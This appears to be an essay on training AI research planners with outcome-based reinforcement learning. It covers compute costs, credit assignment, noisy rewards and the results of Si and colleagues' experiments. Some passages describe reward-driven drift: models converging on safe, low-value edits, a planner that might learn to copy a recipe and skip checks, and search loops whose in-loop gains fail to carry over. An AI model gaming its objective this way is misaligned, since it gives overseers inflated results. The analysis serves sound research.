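The experiment by Si and colleagues shows how much computing fast feedback can take. In one run, a model proposed ways to train a small language model, and the team's software tested 8,704 proposals in 68 rounds of 128. Each test took at most 25 minutes on 8 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, so the tests took up to about 29,000 GPU-hours in total.

Suppose each of the 8,704 attempts were instead a research project that kept 8 GPUs busy for a 30-day month. One project would use 5,760 GPU-hours, and the whole run about 50 million. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the cost would rise from about $58,000 to about $100 million. A large lab could pay that, but if each attempt were graded only pass or fail, the run would yield at most 8,704 bits of feedback, or about one kilobyte. It would also cover only one research question, as the original did.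 Some real projects would use far less computing because people spend much of a month reading and writing, but their results would take just as long to arrive.

More chips cannot remove this delay. If the 68 rounds ran one after another, 25-minute tests would take 28 hours, and month-long projects would take more than five and a half years. With about 70,000 GPUs, a lab could run all the projects at once and finish in a month. But every plan would then come from the untrained planner, and testing what it learned from the results would take another month.

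A lab could instead start 128 projects a day and update the planner daily as results came in. This would take about 31,000 GPUs and a little over three months. But each result would come from a plan the planner wrote about 30 updates earlier. By the time the planner was trained on the failure of 1-million-parameter trial runs, it might have stopped proposing them or started combining them with other choices that changed their effect.

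Current training methods handle old attempts badly. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, programs that learned Atari games could use records of play from almost any earlier version of themselves. With language models, even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can make training collapse. One correction multiplies each old attempt's influence by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the older model was. This factor can become enormous for long texts. If the current planner were 1% more likely to write each token of a 1,000-token plan, the plan's influence would grow by a factor of about 21,000. Capping the factor keeps training stable but brings back some of the error that the correction was meant to remove.

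*What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, describes two obstacles to training on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days. One is learning from outdated attempts, and the other is assigning credit over millions of tokens. According to the essay, simple methods might overcome both, because they succeeded in mathematics and code, where many researchers had expected to need step-by-step rewards. The essay is still slightly pessimistic, partly because hard problems usually take many attempts, and slow, expensive tasks allow few.

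### Adding up small lessons

A planner doesn't have to learn everything about a project from that project's outcome, because weak signals accumulate over many attempts. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) explain that features of an attempt that affect the reward consistently correlate with it, while irrelevant features appear with high scores about as often as with low ones. The useful signal therefore adds up, and the rest mostly cancels.

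The same could happen across research projects if their plans have decisions in common. Running the same mixture twice to measure noise is useful in nearly every study of training data, and a similar check is useful in many other fields. Suppose this habit raises a project's chance of success from 45% to 55%. Distinguishing that difference from chance, at two standard errors, would take about 200 projects with the habit and 200 without it. For a habit that adds only two percentage points, it would take about 5,000 of each. Training can start to favor a useful habit before the evidence is that clear, and the same projects can provide evidence about many habits at once. But projects of other kinds provide no evidence about a fact that matters in only one kind of study.

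At 5,760 GPU-hours each, 400 projects would use about 2.3 million GPU-hours. A large lab could probably supply enough compute to learn a few widely useful habits from outcomes, but learning hundreds of small ones would take far more.

### Selecting habits the model already has

Another reply is that a model pre-trained on thousands of papers can already write many kinds of plan, so reinforcement learning may only have to make the good kinds more common.

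Results from mathematics show that a model can improve a lot from little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts at most one bit for each of the 5.3 million episodes in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, or less than a megabyte in total. Yet that training produced the large gains in mathematics that make the model a precedent for the optimistic view. In its own experiments, Thinking Machines left an 8-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a small add-on with about 3 million parameters. On mathematics problems, this worked as well as training the whole model.

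Morris and colleagues went much further, changing only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. A change this small can hardly contain new mathematics, so it probably brought out skills the model already had. Part of the gain may come from how this test setup presented the problems or extracted the answers, since the same model started at 88% in the paper's other setup. The team also notes that the pre-training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

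Whether reinforcement learning can teach planning depends a lot on how often the model already writes good plans. If one plan in a hundred is good, picking out the good ones takes about 6.6 bits, and a run of 8,704 attempts would contain about 87 of them. If one in a million is good, picking them out takes only about 20 bits, but the run would have less than a 1% chance of containing even one for training to reinforce.

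*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts this limit and argues that reinforcement learning works when the desired behaviour is close to what the model already does, and fails when the model would have to learn a lot. Labs therefore add a phase called mid-training, in which the model predicts text that contains many examples of the desired behaviour. A lab training a research planner could use this phase to make the model produce good plans often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

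A rare success may also consist of steps that the model often gets right. In the LessWrong discussion *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, one participant imagines a task that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time would complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training on the separate steps made the model 95% reliable at each one, it would complete the task 36% of the time. Another participant replies that such progress soon reaches a ceiling if training only makes existing skills more reliable. For example, a planner could learn never to forget the token counts but might still never come up with an experiment that no version of it had proposed.

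An Interconnects essay suggests that companies already train long-running agents in pieces. OpenAI said it had trained Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web sources, on tasks that required a browser and the programming language Python. The essay infers that training made the agent more reliable at individual searches and calculations, and that it was then prompted to combine them into long reports. Parts of research planning would suit this approach. For example, a lab can test its choice of trial-model size in hours by comparing the rankings from several sizes. It cannot test a complete division of the work that way, because the parts don't have to fit together until the end.

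### How people learn to plan research

A doctoral student might complete three or four projects. If the student learned about planning only from whether each one succeeded, they would get at most three or four bits of information. Students do learn to plan research, so they must be learning from more than whether their projects succeed.

Much of the feedback comes from inside the project. Feedback on a single experiment can arrive within hours or days, while feedback on whether the project was a good idea may take months or years. People therefore tend to learn to design experiments and read graphs well before they learn to choose projects. They can also learn more from each result by writing down a prediction beforehand and then asking whether luck, execution or judgement explains any difference between the two. In the mixture project, a student who expected two runs on the same mixture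 to agree and saw them disagree would learn why trial size matters long before the confirming run.

Mentors give feedback even faster, since a student can ask which of two experiments to run, predict the answer, and hear the mentor's choice and reasons a minute later. This is closer to supervised learning, in which a model sees the correct answer, than to reinforcement learning from a project's result. The student also learns why the rejected experiment was worse, which they couldn't learn from a pass/fail verdict. Published papers provide more examples, but they are a biased sample because failed projects are seldom published.

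Advice may not be enough, however. One argument is that judgement about which experiments will be informative comes mainly from running experiments, and that most of it is specific to a field. Some general habits carry over, such as looking for the result that would separate two explanations, but experts who change fields usually need time before they contribute much. Better reasoning can help a researcher choose experiments, but the researcher still has to run them. On this view, a planner that had read every laboratory's notes would have a head start but would still need to see how its own plans turned out.

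AI planners would have a large advantage because every copy could learn from the same results. An AI system could learn from thousands of projects, more than any person could finish in a lifetime, so it could learn little from each and still end up with more experience than its teachers. Some of that experience would go out of date, especially in a field that changes as quickly as AI research.

The comparison with people can also mislead. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, another LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that teenagers don't learn to drive in just thirty hours, because they bring years of earlier learning. Doctoral students also start with years of schooling and practical experience, but a pre-trained model starts with far more text. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train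 on tens of trillions of tokens. If people still learn planning from fewer projects, the amount of text they took in earlier can't explain why. The kind of experience may matter more, or people may learn more efficiently.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems will close this gap by inventing better learning methods. Once AI is superhuman at AI research, the argument goes, it could design an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Such an algorithm would remove the need for thousands of month-long projects, but AI would first have to become that good at research without it. Human researchers could plan the work that leads to the algorithm and leave the experiments to AI. If AI had to do the planning too, it would need to learn to plan with today's less efficient methods.

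## Telling a bad plan from bad execution or bad luck

Even fast, cheap results could teach a planner the wrong lesson. A bad plan, such as choosing a data mixture with 1-million-parameter trial models, sometimes passes because a mixture picked almost at random can happen to beat the default. A good plan sometimes fails because an executor mislabels a batch of scientific papers as web pages. Training on these results would make the planner more likely to produce the bad plan and less likely to produce the good one.

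A project's result depends on the plan, the executors, the difficulty of the question and chance. If the score comes from a small experiment, it also depends on whether small models behave like large ones. GRPO removes much of the effect of difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. If the default mixture is hard to beat, for example, all four plans in a group score lower. The other influences remain, because execution and luck differ from plan to plan. Pooling results across questions also brings back the effect of difficulty. If a planner wrote its most careful plans for the hardest questions, the pooled results would make careful planning look harmful.

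### The plan's share of the variation

Suppose good splits of a research question succeed 40% of the time and poor splits 30%, and a planner writes equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 35%. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the results is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The law of total variance divides this into a part that comes from the kind of plan and a part that remains among projects with the same kind of plan:

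$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(R)}_{0.2275} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{plan}])}_{0.0025} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid \text{plan})]}_{0.2250}$$

Suppose a project succeeds 40% of the time with a good split and 30% of the time with a bad one, and the two splits are equally common. The good split raises the chance of success by a third, but the difference between splits explains only about 1% of the variance in results. Each success rate is 0.05 from the average, so the variance between splits is 0.05², or 0.0025. The variance within splits is 0.225, the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.3 × 0.7.

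A lab would need about 350 projects of each kind to tell the two apart at 5% significance and 80% power, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Under the looser rule of two standard errors, about 180 of each would be enough, but the lab would miss the difference about half the time. At 5,760 GPU-hours per month-long project, 700 projects would take about 4 million GPU-hours, which is a lot of compute to establish one fact about planning.

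Executors could also carry out each plan several times and average the results. Averaging shrinks the part of the variance that comes from chance and leaves the plan's part as it was:

| Runs of each plan | Plan's share of the variation in average results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 42% |

Repeating a plan doesn't reduce the number of projects that have to be run. Sixteen runs of one plan use as much computing as one run each of sixteen plans, and a system can learn at least as much from the sixteen plans about which kind of split works in general. Repetition is worthwhile when a lab needs a reliable score for one particular plan, which would take about 92,000 GPU-hours at 16 runs.

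Training can still learn from comparisons that are inconclusive on their own, because small updates add up over many projects. Suppose each pair of projects addresses the same question, one with a good split and one with a poor split. In 28% of pairs only the good split succeeds, in 18% only the poor one does, and in 54% the results match and the pair has no effect. After 100 pairs, the good split has an expected lead of 10 updates with a standard deviation of about 7, so there is still some chance that training has favored the poor split. After 1,000 pairs, the expected lead is 100 and the standard deviation is about 21.

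Averaging over many projects reduces the effect of chance, but it cancels only errors that go in both directions. If an executor is always bad at fitting curves, or small-scale trials always make the same choices look better than they are, training on a thousand more projects will reinforce the wrong lesson.

### When the executor changes

In one experiment, Si and colleagues had GPT-5 implement research ideas that Claude-4.5-Sonnet had proposed. When Claude-4.5-Sonnet implemented its own ideas for improving a GRPO training recipe, 84% of them ran and produced a valid result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. On the other task, training a small language model more efficiently, the rate was 90% with Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 78% with GPT-5.

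These rates measure only whether the code ran, not whether the ideas were good. GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than the Claude models did of theirs, so the drop may be due more to weaker coding than to a mismatch between proposer and executor. Either way, half of the ideas that could have earned a score on the GRPO task with one executor couldn't earn one with the other.

The executor's reliability can determine which plan training favours. Suppose an ambitious plan lowers the loss by 10 units when it runs, a plain plan lowers it by 5, and a crashed project scores zero. If the executor finishes the plain plan 90% of the time and the ambitious plan 42% of the time, the plain plan averages 4.5 and the ambitious plan averages 4.2, so training favours the plain plan. If the executor instead finishes the ambitious plan 84% of the time, that plan averages 8.4 and training strongly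 favours it.

A planner should learn this caution to some extent, since the head of a laboratory also avoids giving students work they can't do. An AI lab could vary the executors during training and tell the planner which ones it has, so that the planner doesn't stay as cautious when its executors improve, though this would add still more variation to the results.

Executors may also ignore the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had language models write plans, then gave each plan to a generic agent that chose one action at a time. Depending on the model and the test, the agent carried out the planned steps in order in only 12% to 68% of attempts. The rate was lowest for long plans. With one model on a test of web tasks, it fell from about 32% for plans of four or five steps to about 4% for plans of more than ten. If an agent succeeds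 without following the plan, an outcome reward reinforces the plan along with everything else in the attempt, even though the plan contributed little to the success.

Oota and colleagues then replaced the generic agent with executors built for particular kinds of plan, such as dividing a task among workers or trying several candidate plans. The success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on a test of software repair. Trying several candidates and keeping the most promising attempt worked best on ALFWorld, so some of the gain there probably comes from the extra attempts. Still, the same models looked like much worse planners with the generic agent.

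A person would read the project's record to find out what went wrong, and some systems now do the same. In one *CHIME* (2026) case, an agent failed to arrange a delivery that had to arrive before a deadline. Its choices of restaurant, address and items were mostly right, and it followed its schedule, but the plan had treated arriving exactly at the deadline as good enough. The system therefore stored a lesson about deadlines for its planner and did not change its executor's memory. The pass/fail result alone couldn't have justified that decision. This kind of diagnosis is harder in research, where a reader of the record may not know what the right plan would have been.

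### From small experiments to large ones

Because large experiments need so much computing, a lab would want to train its planner on small ones. Si and colleagues used small experiments to train a model that generates research ideas. Their two tasks used models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, each with a fixed amount of training time. Such a limit favours methods that improve results early. A method that starts slowly but wins in a longer run would lose every time, so averaging over thousands of attempts would not correct the bias.

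For example, Claude-4.5-Sonnet found that a simpler algorithm, without GRPO's clipping and reweighting, beat the standard version, and it based its later proposals on that result. The paper reports this as a result for that particular set-up. Clipping exists to keep training stable, so it might matter more in a longer run or with a larger model, but a planner rewarded on the small task would have no incentive to check.

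In the Olmix measurements, ranks from trial models of 1 million parameters had a correlation of 0.73 with large-scale ranks, so they account for about 53% of the variation in those ranks (the square of the correlation). For trial models of 15 million parameters or more, the share is more than 79%. If a lab scored complete plans on 1-million-parameter models, the reward would miss about half of what separates good mixtures from bad ones at full size.

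Training makes this worse because it searches for plans with high scores. Some plans score well because they are good, and others because they work better at small scale than at full size, but the planner is rewarded equally for both. Occasional full-size runs would at least show when the small-scale and full-size rankings start to differ.

### Changing one subtask at a time

To find out what one part of a plan contributes, an experimenter can change that part and keep the rest. In the mixture project, the experimenter could keep the same executors, filters and random seeds, but use trial models with 30 million parameters instead of 1 million. Only the stages after filtering would need repeating, because the filtered text already exists. Using the same filters and seeds also removes some of the luck from the comparison.

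This method can mislead because parts of a plan depend on one another. In the worked example of GRPO, where the trial models had 30 million parameters, adding token counts raised the score from 4 to 10. With trial models of 1 million parameters, the fitted mixture is close to a random pick, and token counts would barely help. An experimenter who started from the poor plan and changed one subtask at a time could conclude that token counts are useless. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but four subtasks with two versions each make 16 plans, and 16 runs per plan would require 256 projects for one research question.

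Oota and colleagues did something similar with whole styles of planning. They ran four styles on every task, regardless of which one the model would have chosen. They could then calculate the success rate of the best single style and the rate a model would reach if it chose the best style for each task. In every pairing of model and test, the model's own choices did worse than using the best single style throughout. Without the full set of runs, these poor choices would have been hard to distinguish from poor execution. The design is practical for household simulations and web pages, where an extra attempt takes little time.

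### Dividing the final reward among the steps

Several recent methods estimate how much each step in an attempt contributed to the outcome, without changing the number of runs. Their developers tested them on simulated household and shopping tasks, simple science games, tool use and web search, but not on research projects.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the benefit of hindsight. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful outcome of an attempt and calculates how probable each of the earlier actions now looks to it. It then divides that probability by the average for all actions in the attempt:

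$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\bar{\pi}_{\text{hind}}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)$ is the hindsight probability of action $a_t$, adjusted for the action's length. An action with a ratio above 1 gets credit on top of the ordinary GRPO advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld.

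The ratio can only be as good as the model's understanding of what leads to success. In a simulated kitchen, a model can easily identify going to the sink as useful, given that a clean plate is on the table. But a planner that wrongly treats 1-million-parameter trials as reliable would credit them for a lucky success. Routine actions can also earn a high ratio without having caused anything, because they look probable with or without knowledge of the outcome. And if failed attempts earn zero, multiplying by the ratio still gives zero, so HCAPO can't pick out the step that went wrong in the 65% of projects that fail in the example above.

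*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts as well as successful ones to judge individual steps. As an agent searches the web, it writes summaries of its progress and cites the earlier steps that supplied important evidence. The algorithm then looks for matching steps in other attempts at the same question. A cited step gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite it, and extra blame if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones do. A step cited in both kinds of attempt gets no extra credit, which keeps the model from rewarding itself simply by citing everything.

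On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard search questions, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing methods by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one, or about seven and five of the 83 questions in the test set. The method assumes that steps recur across attempts and that each contributes independently to the result. Two searches count as the same step if they find mostly the same documents, but it is less clear when two experiments in different plans do. The token-count case also shows that steps in a research plan can be far from independent.

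In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) return to the critic, the second model that PPO trains to predict the score. They first tested how well an ordinary critic could rank alternative actions. From the same point in a task, they tried several actions, continued each one several times and compared the average results with the critic's ranking. The critic ranked actions fairly well near the end of a task but little better than chance far from the end. A plan comes at the very start of a project, where the critic is least accurate.

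Their method, SCALE, adds a direct prediction of the chance that the task will succeed and gives each step credit for changing that chance. Here is how it would ideally treat a poor mixture plan that got lucky:

| Point in the project | Predicted chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before planning | 0.35 | |
| After the plan | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| After the trial runs and the fit | 0.30 | 0 |
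| After the confirming run passes | 1.00 | +0.70 |

The plan gets a small penalty although the project passed, and the lucky confirming run gets the rest. But this works only if each step's credit ignores what happens later. SCALE adds later changes back in, with a weight that shrinks at each step. If the weight didn't shrink, the plan would get −0.05 + 0 + 0.70 = 0.65, which includes all the credit from the lucky run. Liu and colleagues also tried counting only the immediate change, which in theory should best separate planning from luck. On a test of tool use, that version scored 39.75, compared with 51.75 for the full method and 46.25 with no success-based credit, presumably because predictions at neighbouring steps were too noisy to compare directly.

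SCALE also reduces the weight of its success-based credit when the predictions are little better than always guessing the average success rate. This adjustment made a difference of almost four points on the same test. However, one weight covers the whole batch, so accurate predictions late in a project can raise the weight given to useless ones at the planning stage. Even a perfect judge of plans would score only slightly better than that guess. In the 40% and 30% example, knowing the kind of plan lowers the average squared error only from 0.2275 to 0.2250. SCALE beat the best competing methods in most tests, by up to 4.1 percentage points.

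All three methods rely on the model, or a critic trained beside it, learning to recognise useful steps from outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out when that should happen. If a model writes out its thoughts before predicting an outcome, those thoughts must contain information about the individual steps when its predictions are accurate, it can't guess the outcome by a shortcut, and the steps largely determine the outcome. Research plans have trouble meeting the last condition, since in the example they determine about 1% of the outcome.

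A training algorithm could also treat planning and execution as separate decisions from the start. *HiPER* (2026) derives the update for each kind of decision. It has an agent write its subgoals and actions in a fixed format, which at least identifies the words that belong to the plan.

### What theory says about outcome rewards

A learner scored only on outcomes can see what happened at each step but not whether the step was right. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that any test of a step must therefore rely on how much the step changes the distribution of outcomes. Learning from final scores may take more attempts than learning from a score for every step, but *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the number of extra attempts grows only as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

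Their method resembles solving simultaneous equations. If two projects differ only in the size of their trial models and score 10 and 4, the better size is worth 6 points. With many overlapping projects, a regression can estimate a score for every step such that the scores in each project add up to its total. The lab can then train on the estimated scores as if someone had measured them. For tasks with $H$ steps and $n$ recorded attempts, the error from estimating the scores is at most of the order of

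$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring rules that the regression can choose from and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures coverage, which means how well the recorded attempts represent the situations and actions that a better planner would produce.

The theorem assumes that one fixed policy produced all the attempts independently, that the true scoring rule is among the candidates, and that the final score is the exact sum of the step scores. It also requires good coverage, which is a problem for language models. Suppose a project consists of 20 choices between two options, and past planners chose at random. If each choice can be judged without knowing the earlier ones, $C$ is 2, because half of the past attempts made the right choice at any given step. If the situation includes everything that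 happened before, $C$ is about a million, because only about one past attempt in a million followed the best path. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when the model's situation is the whole text so far. To keep $C$ small in a research project, we would need a way to recognise when two different histories have led to the same position.

The amount of data a learner needs also depends heavily on whether the step scores add up to the final score. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study this with noisy final scores. When the scores add up and coverage is good, they find that learning from totals increases the data needed by a factor of the number of steps, and they prove that no method can avoid this. If a project succeeds only when all $H$ stages succeed, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ attempts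 in the worst case, or about a million for 20 stages. A failed project then looks the same whether one stage went wrong or all of them did. A pass/fail verdict on a chain of research subtasks is much closer to this case than to a sum, although a planner that starts with some knowledge of research won't face the worst case at every stage. Partial results would help, which is why milestone rewards are attractive.

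Both of these results concern a fixed set of past attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses its own attempts, as a planner in training would. The number of attempts its algorithm needs grows with the cube of the number of steps. This result assumes that the learner's candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values, that they can also represent the result of each step of the calculation, and that some manageable set of experience covers whatever any policy might do. In each round, the algorithm makes one attempt for every possible switching point, following its best current policy up to that point and a fixed default policy afterward. This is a systematic version of changing part of a plan. For research projects with 20 steps, each round would require 20 projects.

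The same paper describes a two-step task that is easy to learn from a score at each step. When the learner sees only the total score, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. A short task with a complicated reward can therefore be harder to learn than a long one with a simple reward. The paper also shows that a learner can get permanently stuck if it first fits a reward model to outcomes and then explores using only that model. A lab therefore has reason to keep updating any plan grader it trains on past projects.

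These theorems support the optimistic view in one respect, by showing that final scores can contain enough information to teach individual steps. Jia and colleagues suspect that where outcome training lags behind, the algorithms are the cause. But the theorems' guarantee doesn't cover GRPO, because GRPO doesn't estimate a score for each step.

They also prove that if a learner can continue a task several times from any point, it can use the advantage of each step as its reward. The advantage is how much better the task goes on average after a given choice than after the usual choices at that point. Training on the advantage leads to the same best policy as training on the real outcome, provided that the estimates are accurate and the effects of actions are known. In mathematics, estimating an advantage means having a model finish a half-written solution a few dozen times. For the choice of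 trial size in the mixture project, each continuation would include trial runs, a fit and a confirming run.

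## What happened when models were trained on experiment results

Si and colleagues have come closest to training a model on the results of real AI research. Their model proposed single ideas, such as changing how a network rescales its activations, and an automated system carried out each one whole, so the experiment did not train decomposition. The research question and the score were also fixed in advance. Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that in open-ended research, someone must choose a direction before any reliable score exists. But the scores in Si and colleagues' experiment came from actual training runs, so it shows how this kind of reward changes what a model proposes.

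### From an idea to a score

The automated system has three parts. The implementer gives an idea and the existing code to a language model, which drafts ten versions of the code changes. If a draft doesn't fit the code, the model has two chances to repair it, and the implementer keeps the first version that fits. The scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker runs the experiment and records the result.

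Si and colleagues took their pre-training problem from the nanoGPT speedrun, a race to reach a target loss. For the reinforcement learning runs, they fixed the training time instead, and the score was one divided by the loss. In their mathematics problem, the ideas had to improve a GRPO recipe for training a model on mathematics questions. The score was the highest accuracy that model reached on a validation set within a fixed time. On both problems, an idea could be anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture.

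The model in training was Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. It received one prompt per problem, containing the baseline code and a request for an improvement. In each round it wrote 128 ideas for the pre-training problem or 256 for the mathematics problem, and standard GRPO updated the model using their scores. An idea that produced no valid result scored zero.

### The average rose but the best idea didn't improve

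| | Pre-training problem | Mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of training | 68 | 40 |
| Average score at the start | 0.194 | 0.253 |
| Average score at the end | 0.246 | 0.343 |
| Score of the unchanged baseline | 0.307 | 0.480 |
| Best score in each round | No clear rise | No clear rise |

Even after training, the average idea scored worse than leaving the code alone, because the average includes zeros from failed runs. The averages could have risen as much as they did just because more ideas ran, even if the working ideas were no better. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, the same gains would have come from the share of ideas that ran rising from 63% to 80% on the first problem and from 53% to 71% on the second. The true shares may differ, since some working ideas beat the baseline and others fell short of it.

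Its proposals also became much more alike. On the pre-training problem, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last. One replaced RMSNorm, a method of rescaling the activations inside a network, with a similar method called LayerNorm. The other averaged the model's weights over recent training steps.

The model's reasoning before each idea quickly grew shorter during training, whereas DeepSeek-R1's grew longer. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often. The executor saw only the finished idea, so the length of the reasoning couldn't have directly caused the failures. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were harder to implement, and that the model learned to avoid both long reasoning and complicated ideas.

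### Why the reward favoured safe ideas

The scores on the pre-training problem show how this happened. The baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a score of 0.307. The lowest loss in the whole study, which came from a separate search described below, was 3.141 and would have scored 0.318. Now take a group in which 63% of the ideas run and match the baseline, the rest fail, and a single idea reaches that record loss. GRPO would assign roughly these advantages:

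| Result of the idea | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The code fails | 0 | −1.31 |
| It runs and matches the baseline | 0.307 | +0.76 |
| It reaches the lowest loss in the study | 0.318 | +0.84 |

The record-breaking idea gets only about a tenth more reinforcement than a harmless change that achieves nothing. An ambitious kind of idea that reached the record loss every time it ran would still earn less on average than the harmless change if more than 3.5% of its attempts failed to run.

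On the mathematics problem, good ideas scored further above the baseline. An idea that reached 69.4% accuracy, the best result in the study, could fail about 31% of the time and still match the baseline's 48.0% on average. The best score didn't improve on this problem either, so the narrow range of scores on the pre-training problem can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

Training also favors ideas that the model already proposes often. The two common changes made up 40% of its proposals on the pre-training problem, so whenever they scored above the group's average, dozens of attempts pushed the weights in the same direction. An idea that the model proposes once in a thousand attempts would appear in only about one group in eight, and even then its code might crash. Every update that makes the common ideas more likely also leaves less probability for the rare one, so after enough rounds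 the model may never propose it again.

In research, the best result usually matters more than the average, because a lab can adopt the one recipe that works and discard the rest. Suppose a safe idea always gains 1 point and a risky one has a 1% chance of gaining 50. The safe idea gains more on average, 1 point versus 0.5. But a lab that tries 128 different risky ideas has a 72% chance of finding at least one that gains 50 points.

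That reasoning depends on quick attempts and on being able to recognise the best one. If each attempt were a month-long project and the lab could run only four, the chance of a large gain would be about 4%. Caution is therefore more justified for a research planner than for a model that proposes 25-minute experiments. But in the mixture project, a planner under the same pressure could learn to copy a published recipe and skip the trial runs, because such a plan almost never fails to produce a result.

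### What evolutionary search found

Si and colleagues also used their executor for evolutionary search, which leaves the model's weights alone and puts earlier results into its prompt. At first, half of each new batch consisted of variations on ideas that had beaten the baseline, and for the other half the model had to propose something different from a sample of earlier ideas. The share of variations then grew from round to round. Within ten rounds, the search found these recipes:

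| | Accuracy on mathematics | Time to reach the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from students on a Stanford course who were assigned the same problem. For pre-training, the comparison is with the public speedrun leaderboard as of December 2025. The recipe the search found took about nine times as long as the best one on the leaderboard.

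The search did far better than reinforcement learning with far fewer ideas, 500 to 800 per model compared with 8,704 and 10,240 in the two reinforcement learning runs. But this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, because the search used Claude-4.5-Opus, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5, which are much stronger than the Qwen3-30B model used for reinforcement learning. In a fairer comparison, which used only GPT-5, three rounds of search produced clearly better pre-training recipes than 240 ideas the model wrote without seeing any results.

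Unlike training, search doesn't make the model less likely to try something similar after a failed run. The run uses up some computing, but the best recipe so far stays available. The best pre-training recipe, from Claude-4.5-Opus, combined weight averaging with wider layers, extra connections between layers and carefully tuned learning rates. Weight averaging was one of the two changes that Qwen3-30B kept proposing.

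Only Opus kept improving over the search's ten rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet's 69.4% came largely from precise tuning of settings after it had found a simpler training algorithm. That figure is the highest result from many checkpoints and ideas on the same validation set that guided the search, so some of the gain may be luck.

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem over much longer searches. A model (mainly Claude Opus 4.7) repeatedly proposed a change to a training program, ran the program for up to five minutes and kept the change if the score improved. The model's weights stayed fixed. The text of the edits continued to vary, but over 500 attempts the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70% on all four tasks. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's wording more random, barely helped.

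The team also measured each improved program on related tests that the proposing model never saw. After 300 attempts, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on those tests. The figures for a task that trained a small model to solve mathematics problems are typical:

| Method | Gain inside the loop | Share that carried over | Gain on the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
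| Ordinary loop | 11.7 points | 38% | 4.4 points |
| Random choice from the model's first ideas | 5.6 points | 74% | 4.1 points |
| Loop with the diversity method | 11.5 points | 74% | 8.5 points |

The last column is the product of the two before it. By that measure, 300 rounds of feedback gave the ordinary loop almost no advantage over picking edits at random. Some of its gain may have failed to carry over because the other tests included general science questions, where an improvement in school mathematics needn't carry over in full. But the diversity method had the same tests and nearly the same gain inside the loop, and about twice as much of its gain carried over.

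That method, DAPS, favours kinds of change that the loop has rarely tried recently and rejects proposals too similar to the last 200 accepted ones. Every ten attempts, it compares the loop's score with the score on a separate test and undoes recent changes if the gap has grown too large. Averaged over the four tasks, the share of the gain that carried over rose from 44% to 79%. With only the two diversity rules, and no access to the separate test, the share was 71%. On further tests that no part of the system had used, 74% of the gain carried over with the full method and 41% with the ordinary loop.

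So a model's proposals can become less varied without reinforcement learning. The model starts out proposing some kinds of change more often than others, and keeping high-scoring proposals as examples in its prompt strengthens that tendency. Reinforcement learning also stores the tendency in the model's weights, where a new prompt can't easily remove it.

### A poor objective or a weak executor?

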